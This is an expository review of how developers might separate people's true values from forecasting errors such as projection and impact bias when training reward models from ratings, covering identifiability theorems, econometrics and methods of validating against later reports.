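Even when α is the same for all raters and options, it can reverse a ranking, because options differ in their value under present tastes. Raters choose the wrong future if their present tastes favour it by more than (1 − α)/α times the amount by which their future tastes favour the other one. This factor is 1.5 at an α of 0.4 and 2.2 at 0.31, the rough estimate from the snack experiment. The error need not apply to everything in a description. In Kaufmann's model of effort, α distorts a person's forecast of how unpleasant the work will become but not her forecast of how much she will value the pay, since her taste for money hardly changes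 while she works.

Dividing by 1 − α also enlarges random error. At an α of 0.4, a bad mood that lowers the rater's forecast by 0.5 points lowers the corrected value by 0.83 points, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many raters to regain the precision of the uncorrected average. At an α of 0.8, she needs 25 times as many. Random error in the answers about present tastes increases the error further. A better fitting method would not remove the problem, because each answer contains less information about future tastes, which make up only 60 per cent of the forecast when α is 0.4. Correcting for impact bias reduces random error when κ is above 1. Halving B's forecast halves its random error, but it also halves the differences between futures of that kind.

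### Inferring values and errors together

Researchers have tried this procedure on other errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. A model that allows only random mistakes has to treat her route as one.

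Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their "naive" agents do not foresee how tempting the doughnuts will be up close. This resembles projection bias, since a naive agent assumes she will value things later as she does now. "Sophisticated" agents foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

The researchers' error model covers what a person believes about which places are open, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how random her choices are. They gave all the numerical quantities uniform priors, including the value of each restaurant to her. They then used a program to calculate how probable each combination in a grid was, given her route, and found that Alice was either naive or very random in her choices. If she was naive, the café had to be worth more to her than the doughnuts, because she headed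 for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

The researchers compared such inferences with those of human judges. In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought so. With a reported margin of error of 7 points, the judges' result is consistent with an even split, so it offers little support for either conclusion.

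The other tests were more favourable. In one, 120 people who knew that the agent had gone to the café before judged that the most plausible explanation of its routes was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. Their three most common types of explanation were also the model's three highest-rated, although time inconsistency ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences.

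The agents were fictional, so they had no true preferences for the model to recover. The tests show that the model's inferences resemble those of ordinary observers. Matching observers would be a poor standard for imagined futures, because observers who have never used a wheelchair would probably make the same mistakes as the raters. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for further work.

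### Learning each person's bias from purchases

Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, estimated projection bias from 197,438 purchases by 20,899 customers of Steam, an online video game shop. A customer who wants one game can buy it alone at full price or pay more for a discounted bundle that includes it. The bundle is worth buying if she will want the other games later.

Li and Zhao could not use the formula with α, because it requires each customer's true future preferences, which the purchase records do not contain. They assumed instead that customers misjudge a probability:

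perceived probability of needing the other games = (actual probability)^a

An exponent a of 1 means no bias. If the actual probability is 25 per cent, a customer with an exponent of 0.5 behaves as if it were 50 per cent, and one with an exponent of 2 behaves as if it were about 6 per cent. A second exponent distorts the probability of not needing the games in the same way. The model learns one pair of coefficients for each customer and another for each game, and averages the two pairs to get the exponents.

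Li and Zhao measured how well each model predicted bundle purchases by its F1 score, which is 1 when the model predicts every bundle purchase that happened and none that didn't. Probe scored 0.709, the best other method scored 0.689, and a version of Probe with every exponent set to 1 scored 0.569. Probe's lead was much larger when they trained the models on only 1 per cent of the training data. An explicit error model may therefore be most useful when data are scarce, as they would be for ratings of unusual futures.

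The gap between 0.569 and 0.709 doesn't establish Li and Zhao's conclusion that customers have projection bias. The exponents are the only part of their model that varies from one customer to another, so setting them all to 1, which gave the 0.569, removes every difference between people, including differences in taste. When they gave everyone the same biased exponents, the score was 0.570, almost the same as with no bias. The personal exponents clearly help to predict purchases, but they may do so by recording who likes owning a lot of games.

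The "actual" probability has a similar weakness. Li and Zhao approximated it by dividing the number of people who bought the bundle by the number who bought the main game, and they used the same figure for all customers. A collector who will play every game in the bundle therefore looks like someone who overestimates her needs. They also had to guess what each customer was choosing between. If she bought a bundle, they assumed she had originally wanted the game she went on to play most. If she bought a single game, they assumed she had seen the cheapest bundle containing it.

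The playing times could have supported a better test. If customers with low exponents really overestimated their needs, they should have left more of the extra games unplayed. Li and Zhao report only how well the model predicts purchases.

They also suggest that platforms could aim bundle promotions at the customers with the strongest bias. A shop that did this would use its estimate of the error to maximise sales instead of correcting for it. The same fitted model would work for either purpose.

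### Correcting stated values

Decision analysts began correcting people's answers before machine-learning researchers did. To measure how much someone values an outcome, an analyst can ask which sure outcome would be as good as a given gamble, or what odds would make a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. If people maximised expected utility, both questions would yield the same values, but in practice the values differ systematically.

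Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, attributed the difference to errors that prospect theory describes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. They corrected the answers using existing estimates of the size of these effects, and the discrepancies in their experiment disappeared. They recommended using the corrected values to advise people whenever an analyst cannot resolve the inconsistencies with them in person. Developers who work with thousands of anonymous raters usually cannot do so.

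Health economists have since applied this approach to states of health, which they weight on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. In a time trade-off, someone who considers six years in full health as good as ten years in severe pain gives the pain a weight of 0.6. In a standard gamble, someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of immediate death to be rid of back pain gives it a weight of 0.9. The two methods usually produce different weights for the same state. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured respondents' loss aversion and probability weighting, corrected their answers for both, and found that the differences were no longer significant for any of the states they studied.

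Such corrections can be large. *The Corrective Approach* (2019), a review of this work by the same three economists, describes a state with moderate difficulty in walking and slight pain. The two methods gave this state weights of 0.61 and 0.71, but after correction both gave about 0.45. For an imaginary treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores full health, the correction would lower the cost of each healthy year gained from about €51,000 or €68,000, depending on the method, to about €36,000. A health service that would refuse the treatment at the original price might well fund it at the corrected one.

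The review warns that the agreement between the methods may be an artefact. An earlier correction of this kind pushed answers towards the middle of the scale, and two methods will agree if all their answers end up there. Changing every weight to 0.5 would make the methods agree perfectly, but it would also remove all the information in the weights. The economists also point out that a strong dislike of losses may be a real preference. They suggest removing it from the weights and letting policymakers add it back openly if they think it should count.

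None of these studies shows that a correction produces better values. Evans and colleagues matched the judgements of observers, Li and Zhao predicted purchases, and the corrections based on prospect theory made people's answers more consistent. Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues came closer to testing the values themselves by asking people whether the corrected weights reflected their preferences (*The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, 2023).

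The researchers asked 66 students in Germany to imagine falling ill at 50 and living for another 20 years, then asked how many of those years they would give up for full health. Separate questions about gambles measured each student's loss aversion. The researchers reasoned that people who hate losing years will give up few of them even to escape a bad state, so their answers make the state look better than they think it is. A student who would give up 4 of the 20 years gives the state an uncorrected weight of 0.8. If we ignore a smaller adjustment for how people value additional years, the correction lowers this weight to 0.51 at the group's median loss aversion of 3.8.

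The students then saw both weights for each state and chose the one that better matched their own view. Finally, they set a weight themselves with a slider.

| State of health | Uncorrected weight | Corrected weight | Weight set with the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Most severe | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Most students preferred the uncorrected weights, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. The slider weights suggest that the correction went in the right direction but too far. The students lowered their weights by about 40 per cent as much as the correction did for the two worse states, and by about 5 per cent as much for the mildest. Correcting only for how people value additional years changed the weights much less. For the two worse states, it came closer to the slider weights than the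 full correction or no correction did.

The correction also increased the spread of the weights for the two milder states, from a standard deviation of about 0.17 to about 0.24, possibly because it added random error from measuring loss aversion. It reduced the spread for the most severe state. Richelshagen and colleagues suspect the assumed reference point may be the problem. The formula treats the years a student gives up as a loss, but some evidence suggests that people use other reference points in this task, in which case the correction would be too strong.

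The slider weights are not ground truth either. The students were 25 on average and were imagining an illness at 50, so the same forecasting errors could have affected their first answers, their choices between the two weights and their use of the slider. A stricter test would compare corrected forecasts with the reports of people who later lived with the illness.

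## Why ratings alone cannot separate values from errors

With enough comparisons, a developer could work out that raters forecast values of −4 and −6 for the two invented futures, A and B. She would still not know whether B is worth −3, with a κ of 2, or −6, with no bias. Both explanations predict that 88 per cent of raters will choose A over B, and their predictions for every other comparison are also the same.

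Any other κ would fit equally well, with B worth −6/κ. If raters judge A correctly, so that it is worth −4, the κ for B determines which future is better:

| κ for B | Value of B | Better future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | A, by 2 points |
| 1.5 | −4 | Neither |
| 2 | −3 | B, by 1 point |
| 3 | −2 | B, by 2 points |

More comparisons of the same kind do not help. Suppose raters exaggerate ten futures by the same κ. The developer can infer ten forecasts from their choices but has eleven unknowns, the ten values and κ. An eleventh future would add one forecast and one unknown. Gambles do not help either, because a gamble with equal chances of B and life today has a forecast of −3 under both explanations.

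Projection bias causes the same problem. In the earlier example, a forecast of −3 implied a value of −1 when α was 0.4, but it would imply a value of −3 if α were 0.

When two theories make the same predictions, no observation can change their relative probability. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on this problem, points out that either theory will do for someone who only wants predictions. The difference matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to aim for A or B.

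### Any reward fits any behaviour

The difficulty is not peculiar to κ and α. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two functions. Her reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. Her planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

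p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of a person's reasoning, including her biases. For a rater, a situation is a pair of descriptions, A and B, and an action is a choice between them. R contains the values of A and B, while p contains κ, β and the logistic formula.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy. Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

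The raters' choices are therefore compatible with a wish for company, a wish for loneliness or no wishes at all. Probability theory does not get around this. To calculate how probable a person's behaviour is under a given reward function, one has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

The last term, P(p), is the probability of each planner before anyone observes any behaviour. Without it, the sum cannot be computed. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

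They also describe how much reward a system could lose through this ignorance. Regret is the difference between the best expected reward a system could have achieved and the reward it does achieve. A result by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the system does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose a system has to choose between two futures, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the system picks a future worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A system that always picks the same future risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other method does better. This bound applies only to the worst case and does not imply that the worst reward function is likely.

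Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, behaviour doesn't reveal the absolute level of the rewards, but this is harmless because the level affects no decision. Watching a perfectly rational agent in too few environments can also leave its rewards unclear, but watching it in more environments solves that. When the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments may not help.

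### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not eliminate a planner that ignores the reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object's description.

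They consider three "degenerate" explanations, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants:

- The reward is zero for everything, and an indifferent planner produces the policy anyway. The rater cares about nothing and gives her answers out of habit.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The rater values giving exactly the answers she gives.
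- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and an "anti-greedy" planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The rater hates her answers and always does what she hates most.

The degenerate explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the simplest explanation possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. A short addition to a program for the policy is also enough to produce any of the degenerate explanations. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that finds the largest number in a list. If the shortest program for a rater's policy were a million bits long, each degenerate explanation might need a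 few hundred more.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is the single character 0, making it by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a language in which the steps of their construction take only short programs. Ordinary programming languages appear to meet this condition.

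They also prove that a reward function and its exact opposite are about equally complex. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, one can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that first reverses the signs back. Describing these two reversals takes very little extra code. In the example, A could be worth +4 with a κ of −1, and B could be worth +3 with a κ of −2. The forecasts would still be −4 and −6, but the raters would be dreading two futures that they would enjoy. κ is probably positive, but a developer who insists on this did not learn it from the ratings.

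Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not affect the indifferent planner, because running it takes about as long as computing the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would still allow an explanation that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the others, since this can divide the complexity in any proportion.

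Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and errors, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Nothing above proves this, and they argue for it separately. One reason they give is that a sensible explanation requires a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and person, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

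Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour does not determine what counts as an error, so a sensible explanation of behaviour must contain extra information. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle about gambles, respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read values off behaviour, without success. They acknowledge that these arguments are mostly qualitative. A precise definition of a sensible explanation would probably solve the original problem.

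### Whether the sensible explanation could be the simplest

The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. Perhaps people have goals that they pursue imperfectly, and the shortest program that reproduces a rater's choices works by representing her goals and biases. Every degenerate explanation contains the policy, so it would have to include this program and add something to it. A search through explanations in order of length would then find the sensible one first. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs would still hold, because the degenerate explanations would be only slightly longer.

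If this is possible, their reasons for the conjecture are much weaker. A sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest one available, since human behaviour is very complex too. The sensible explanation contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every other explanation, because each has to specify one planner and reward function out of the many pairs that fit. A long record of failure is also weak evidence, since physicists have not finished their search for the laws of nature either.

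Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by applying a planner to a reward function. One could also "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. By the same reasoning as before, this explanation is close to the simplest possible, but few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple theories.

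One answer, which is only partly convincing, is that physicists mostly want to predict events, and a preference for simplicity may well be enough for that. Predicting events corresponds to predicting a rater's choices, and dividing those choices into values and errors is a further task. But physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need to separate the laws from the initial conditions. The developer similarly wants to know what raters would have said without their errors.

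A stronger answer is that a sensible explanation has to describe both what a rater does and how far each choice falls short of what would be best for her. The degenerate explanations need almost no description of the shortfall, since under two of them she never falls short and under the third she always falls short by the same amount. The sensible explanation is therefore usually longer. It could be as short as the degenerate ones only if some simple rule derived the errors from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, but that does not prove that none exists.

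An explanation can be almost as simple as another and still be much less probable. A common way to formalise the preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. Ten extra bits would then make it about 1,000 times less probable, which might be enough to rule out a reversed reward function. However, changing the programming language in which the explanations are written can easily alter their lengths by more than ten bits, so a developer could not rely on such small differences.

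Neither side has settled whether a perfect search for the simplest explanation would find people's values. For imagined futures, a preference for simplicity may even favor the wrong explanation. "B is worth −6" is simpler than "B is worth −3 and κ is 2", so a developer who preferred the simpler explanation would conclude that raters had made no error. The developer would have reason to prefer the longer one only if the same κ also explained something else, such as what people report after living through B.

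### What a narrower set of errors makes possible

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. She only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, yet he considers it wide open.

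Christiano thinks that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing a machine learning model, is the wrong one here. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes, so it can only imitate her. If raters prefer A to B, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also rank A above B, even if B is better. To do better than the raters, a developer has to specify which parts of their behaviour to discard as errors, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that. This is why Christiano calls the error model, which makes that specification, "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

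He is more hopeful about narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He contrasts these with designing a city or running a company. Judging a life forty years ahead seems closer to designing a city, because it involves health, family, work and money all at once and the rater has never done it.

Christiano's exception is consistent with the theorem, which holds only because it allows any planner. If the developer considers a small family of planners, the data may determine which of them is correct. For example, Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment produced four averages, one for each combination of present and future hunger. The formula for projection bias must fit these with three unknowns: the value of an unhealthy snack to a hungry person, its value to a full person, and α. If the formula is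 right, the data determine α and leave one average over to test the formula.

If the formula is wrong, α may not measure an error. A hungry worker who orders a chocolate bar for next week may enjoy ordering it. To call her choice a mistake, the developer has to assume that the snack's value depends on her appetite when she eats it, not when she orders it. Most people would accept that assumption, but the orders are no evidence for it.

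Impact bias is harder to identify than projection bias. Workers with projection bias contradict one another because their choices about the same snack at the same future hour depend on how hungry they are now. Alice, the doughnut eater in Evans and colleagues' study, was also inconsistent. But a rater who exaggerates the effects of future events can be consistent, and her forecasts can match values that someone else might sincerely hold. Even with a small family of error models, a developer cannot identify her κ without also restricting what she could value.

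Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for premises about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot learn these premises from observation, but they rely on them all the time. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions in this situation, but she makes the same call under both.

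A friend could probably tell which it was by watching Alice play other hands. But the friend would interpret those hands using normative assumptions too, such as the assumption that Alice does not secretly prefer losing whenever she seems to be trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

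They do not think the problem is hopeless. They consider it too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random noise, and too weak to assume only that the explanation is simple, but they see many possible assumptions in between. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, starting from noisy rationality. For a correction of κ, the most important normative assumption is probably that a future is worth what it will feel like to the person living it. A rater might disagree because she cares about walking for its own sake, even if she knows that she would be nearly as happy in a wheelchair. Her forecast would then look exaggerated compared with the happiness of wheelchair users, although she had made no mistake.

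### The same problem in econometrics

Economists who infer preferences from choices have known about a similar problem since at least the 1990s. They usually assume that people are rational, so the ambiguity they face does not come from biases. Rawat and Rust conclude that unless the economist adds further restrictions, choices alone cannot determine all three of a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and her discount factor (how much she values the future relative to the present).

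The data contain too little information to determine all of the model's unknowns. Suppose a person can be in ten situations and has three possible actions in each. Even perfect data contain only 20 independent probabilities, two for each situation. The model has about 300 unknowns, most of them beliefs about how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that fits any behaviour. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Her behaviour is then optimal by construction, although this reward function generally differs from her true one. This reward function closely resembles the degenerate explanation in which a rater values giving exactly the answers she gives.

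Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different predictions in new situations. Suppose a woman moves to the town where her sister lives. Perhaps moving costs her 2 units of reward and her sister's company is worth 5. Or perhaps she values the move itself at 3 and does not care about the company. If we ignore discounting, moving is worth 3 in total either way, so both explanations predict that she will go. But if her sister has just left town, she would stay at home under the first explanation and still move under the second.

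This is a serious problem for studies of new policies, such as the one on the Danish car tax, and for a developer who corrects forecasts. Some predictions are safe because every reward function that fits the data produces them, but others depend heavily on the restrictions the economist chose.

One common restriction is "rational expectations", the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The economist can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. Another restriction is to treat the discount factor as known. Even with both, the economist has to restrict the rewards, for instance by assuming that the reward for one action in each situation is known. In the example with ten situations, that leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 probabilities, so the data determine the remaining rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the other estimates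 will be wrong too, even though the model fits perfectly.

A developer who studies forecasting errors cannot assume rational expectations. If people's beliefs about the future include beliefs about how they will feel, that assumption fixes κ at 1 and α at 0 before the developer looks at the data.

The alternative is to assume the rewards and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With a few restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The assumption about rewards is easy to defend in tennis because the game has a score, but there is no comparable score for how good a person's life is at seventy.

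### When the ambiguity matters

A developer may not need to know every value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out when she can ignore the ambiguity. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, even with an unlimited supply, and let g(R) be the decision that she would make if she knew R. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂:

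f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, all the reward functions that fit the data have to lead to the same decision. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to aim for A or B. Given a forecast of −6 for B, A is better whenever κ is below 1.5. If she were confident that κ lies between 1 and 1.28, roughly the range from the laboratory studies of small sums of money, she could put B's worth between −6 and −4.7. A is better throughout that range, so she would not need to know κ exactly. If κ could be anywhere between 1 and 2, the decision would depend on its value.

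Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A developer therefore cannot separate κ from the value of B by applying a better statistical method to the same choices. They assume that the rule connecting rewards to data is known. A developer who is unsure of the raters' biases does not know this rule, so she faces more ambiguity than their results describe.

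Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test gives only a yes or no, even though the ambiguity might cause very little loss. They start from the feasible set, the set of all reward functions that fit the data. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary one and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, and they use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the decision.

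If κ is between 1 and 2, B is worth between −6 and −3. Choosing A loses at most 1 point (if B is worth −3), while choosing B could lose 2 points (if B is worth −6), so the developer should choose A. If she needed a score for B, −4.5 would be the safest because it is off by at most 1.5 points.

The recommendation depends on how large she thinks κ could be. If she allows κ to be as high as 4, B could be worth −1.5. Choosing A could then lose 2.5 points, while choosing B could still lose only 2, so she should choose B. The recommendation changes once κ can exceed 3, even if she considers such values very unlikely, because Lazzati and Metelli's method does not take probabilities into account. The highest κ she is willing to consider can therefore determine the recommendation, and she cannot work out that limit from the ratings.

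Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose another approach, which learns from several people who all behave imperfectly. For each person, the researcher specifies an upper bound on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains only the reward functions that are consistent with every bound. Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They also prove that under certain conditions the remaining reward functions come close to those that fit ideal behaviour, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly perfectly.

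A version of this would settle the question about A and B, but only because of the bound. Suppose the developer declares that raters lose at most half a point on average. If B were worth −3, the 88 per cent who chose A would each lose 1 point, for an average loss of 0.88, so she can rule out that explanation. If B is worth −6, only the 12 per cent who chose B lose anything, and the average loss is 0.24, which the bound allows. She would conclude that κ is no higher than about 1.75. If she had declared a bound of one point, she could not have ruled out a κ of 2. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds are correct. To justify one for raters of distant futures, the developer would need to know how B turns out for the people who live in it.

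## Extra evidence that can tell a value from an error

A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether B is worth −6 with no bias or −3 with a κ of 2, but the two explanations predict different reports from people once they are living in B. To choose between them, she can question raters again when their own state has changed, follow them until the future they rated arrives, ask people who already live that way, or show raters the consequences before they answer. Each method requires a normative assumption, and none works for every future.

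### The same rater in different states

Under projection bias, a rater's forecast changes with her present state even if the future she is judging stays the same. Suppose she rates living up four flights of stairs at age seventy, and the description says her knees will be healthy then. She rates it once with an injured knee and again after it has healed.

| Her knee today | Value under present tastes | Forecast |
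|---|---|---|
| Injured | −6 | −3.0 |
| Healed | −2 | −1.4 |

Her future tastes contribute the same amount to both forecasts, so the difference between the forecasts comes only from her present tastes. Dividing one difference by the other gives the projection weight:

α = (−1.4 − (−3.0)) / (−2 − (−6)) = 1.6 / 4 = 0.4

With α at 0.4, either forecast implies a value of −1 under her future tastes.

The calculation works only if the future state is fixed. A woman with a bad knee might reasonably expect to have bad knees at seventy, regardless of how that future is described. If healing her knee also raised the value under her future tastes from −1 to −0.5, her second forecast would be −1.1 and the slope would be 0.475, so the developer would count some sensible reasoning as bias.

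The rater also has to know the values under her present tastes. If she exaggerates when asked how she would find the stairs tomorrow, and answers −9 and −3 instead of −6 and −2, the slope falls to 0.27. The developer could avoid this for stairs by having her climb them and report how it felt, but a few hours in a wheelchair would be a much poorer guide to living with one.

Even when both conditions hold, the slope measures α only if nothing else scales the forecast. If the rater also has a κ of 2, which doubles the whole forecast, an α of 0.2 and a value of −0.375 under future tastes would produce the same two forecasts, −3.0 and −1.4. Asking her in more states would test whether the forecasts lie on a straight line, but they would under either explanation.

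Random error is less of a problem. If each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the slope from one rater has a standard error of about 0.53, so the developer would need to average the slopes of about 110 raters to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Some raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. To prevent this, she could randomly assign different raters to different states and compare the averages.

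The normative assumption is that the value of a future does not depend on the rater's state when she rates it. Few people would say that a sore knee today makes climbing stairs in forty years worse. The assumption is less convincing when the rater learns something from being in the new state. If a woman rates a childless old age before and after having a child, the second rating may reflect what she has learned as well as what she now feels.

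This method is most practical for temporary states such as hunger, pain and tiredness, but the errors they cause largely cancel out across many raters anyway. A developer cannot vary conditions that nearly all raters share, such as having no experience of disability.

### Forecasts paired with later reports

To measure impact bias, the developer can ask a rater for a forecast, then ask her the same question after the event happens. If she forecasts a drop of 6 points from living in B and later reports a drop of 3, κ is 2. If she reports a drop of 6, κ is 1.

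Only the part of the drop that B caused should count. People's satisfaction changes for many other reasons over several years, so the developer needs a comparison group of similar people who did not end up in B. If their satisfaction fell by 1 point over the same period, B accounts for only 2 of the 3 points and κ is 3. Also, people who move to a town where they know nobody may mind solitude less than most, so a κ measured on them may be wrong for raters who would never move there.

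The later answer can be a choice instead of a report of feelings. In Barkan's experiment, participants planned a gamble and later revised the plan. A random draw settled which of the two decisions counted, so participants had reason to take both seriously. Those deciding for themselves accepted fewer gambles than planned after a win, but more after a loss. Barkan explains this by a shift in the reference point. Someone who has just won judges the next gamble from a higher starting point, where a further gain adds less.

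Barkan treats the gap between plan and decision as a forecasting error. But a person who gambles more than she planned after a loss may be trying to win her money back, and on a calmer day she might say that her plan was the better judgement. The plan needs correcting only if the developer takes the later decision as the standard.

The same choice arises with reports of well-being. κ measures an error only if the developer assumes that the later report is the standard for the earlier forecast. A man who has lived alone for twenty years may report a drop of only 3 points because he has built a good life, or because he has stopped expecting visitors and compares his weeks with other lonely weeks. Many people would want the reward model to treat these cases differently, but his report is the same in both. He may also use the scale differently now, calling a 6 what he would have called a 4 when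 he made the forecast.

The main obstacle for raters of life in old age is the long wait between forecast and report. A thirty-year-old who forecasts her life at seventy can't report on it for forty years, long after the developer has trained the model. Researchers can pair forecasts with reports over a year or two, but the size of the error depends on when they ask, so a κ estimated from the first two years after a change may not apply to the twentieth year.

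### Reports from people who already live that way

The developer can avoid the wait by asking other people who are already in the situation. Psychologists call this "surrogation", because another person's experience stands in for one's own. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested it in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* with students who went on five-minute speed dates.

According to Time magazine, the experiment involved 33 undergraduate women. Before her date, each woman received either a photograph and short profile of the man or only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. She then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that each woman saw the other kind of information after making her prediction. All the women therefore had both kinds of information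 before their dates, so a difference in accuracy could come only from the predictions.

The women who had seen the number made errors 49 per cent smaller on average. The study's abstract gives a sample of 25, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier rating to see. The sample is very small, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, had a similar result. A later grant summary on Grantome reports a replication in Korea.

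To use such reports, the developer compares the raters' average forecast with the average effect among people living in B. If the raters forecast −6 and the residents report −3, κ is 2. This assumes, as before, that later reports are the right standard, and also that the raters would react as the residents do. If B's effect on the raters would be −4.5, their κ is 1.33, and A, at −4, is still the better future for them. A difference of 1.5 points between the groups is therefore enough for the correction to wrongly rank B above A.

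Such differences matter more when people's reactions vary more. Suppose that each rater overestimates the harm of B by 3 points, and that people's actual reactions to B have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average report of many residents would then differ from a typical rater's own actual reaction by about 2 points (root mean square), and the report of one random resident would differ by about 2.8. Both are better than her own forecast, which is off by 3. If the standard deviation were 4 points, her own forecast would be better than either.

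Gilbert argues that reactions usually don't vary much. In the passage National Geographic quotes, he points out that nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and that people tend to live near others who share their tastes. But he accepts, in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, that the method fails when people's reactions differ widely. The speed daters were students at the same university who met the same men within a short time. By contrast, a wheelchair user who is seventy today grew up with different expectations from a thirty-year-old rater and had to deal with different buildings and technology.

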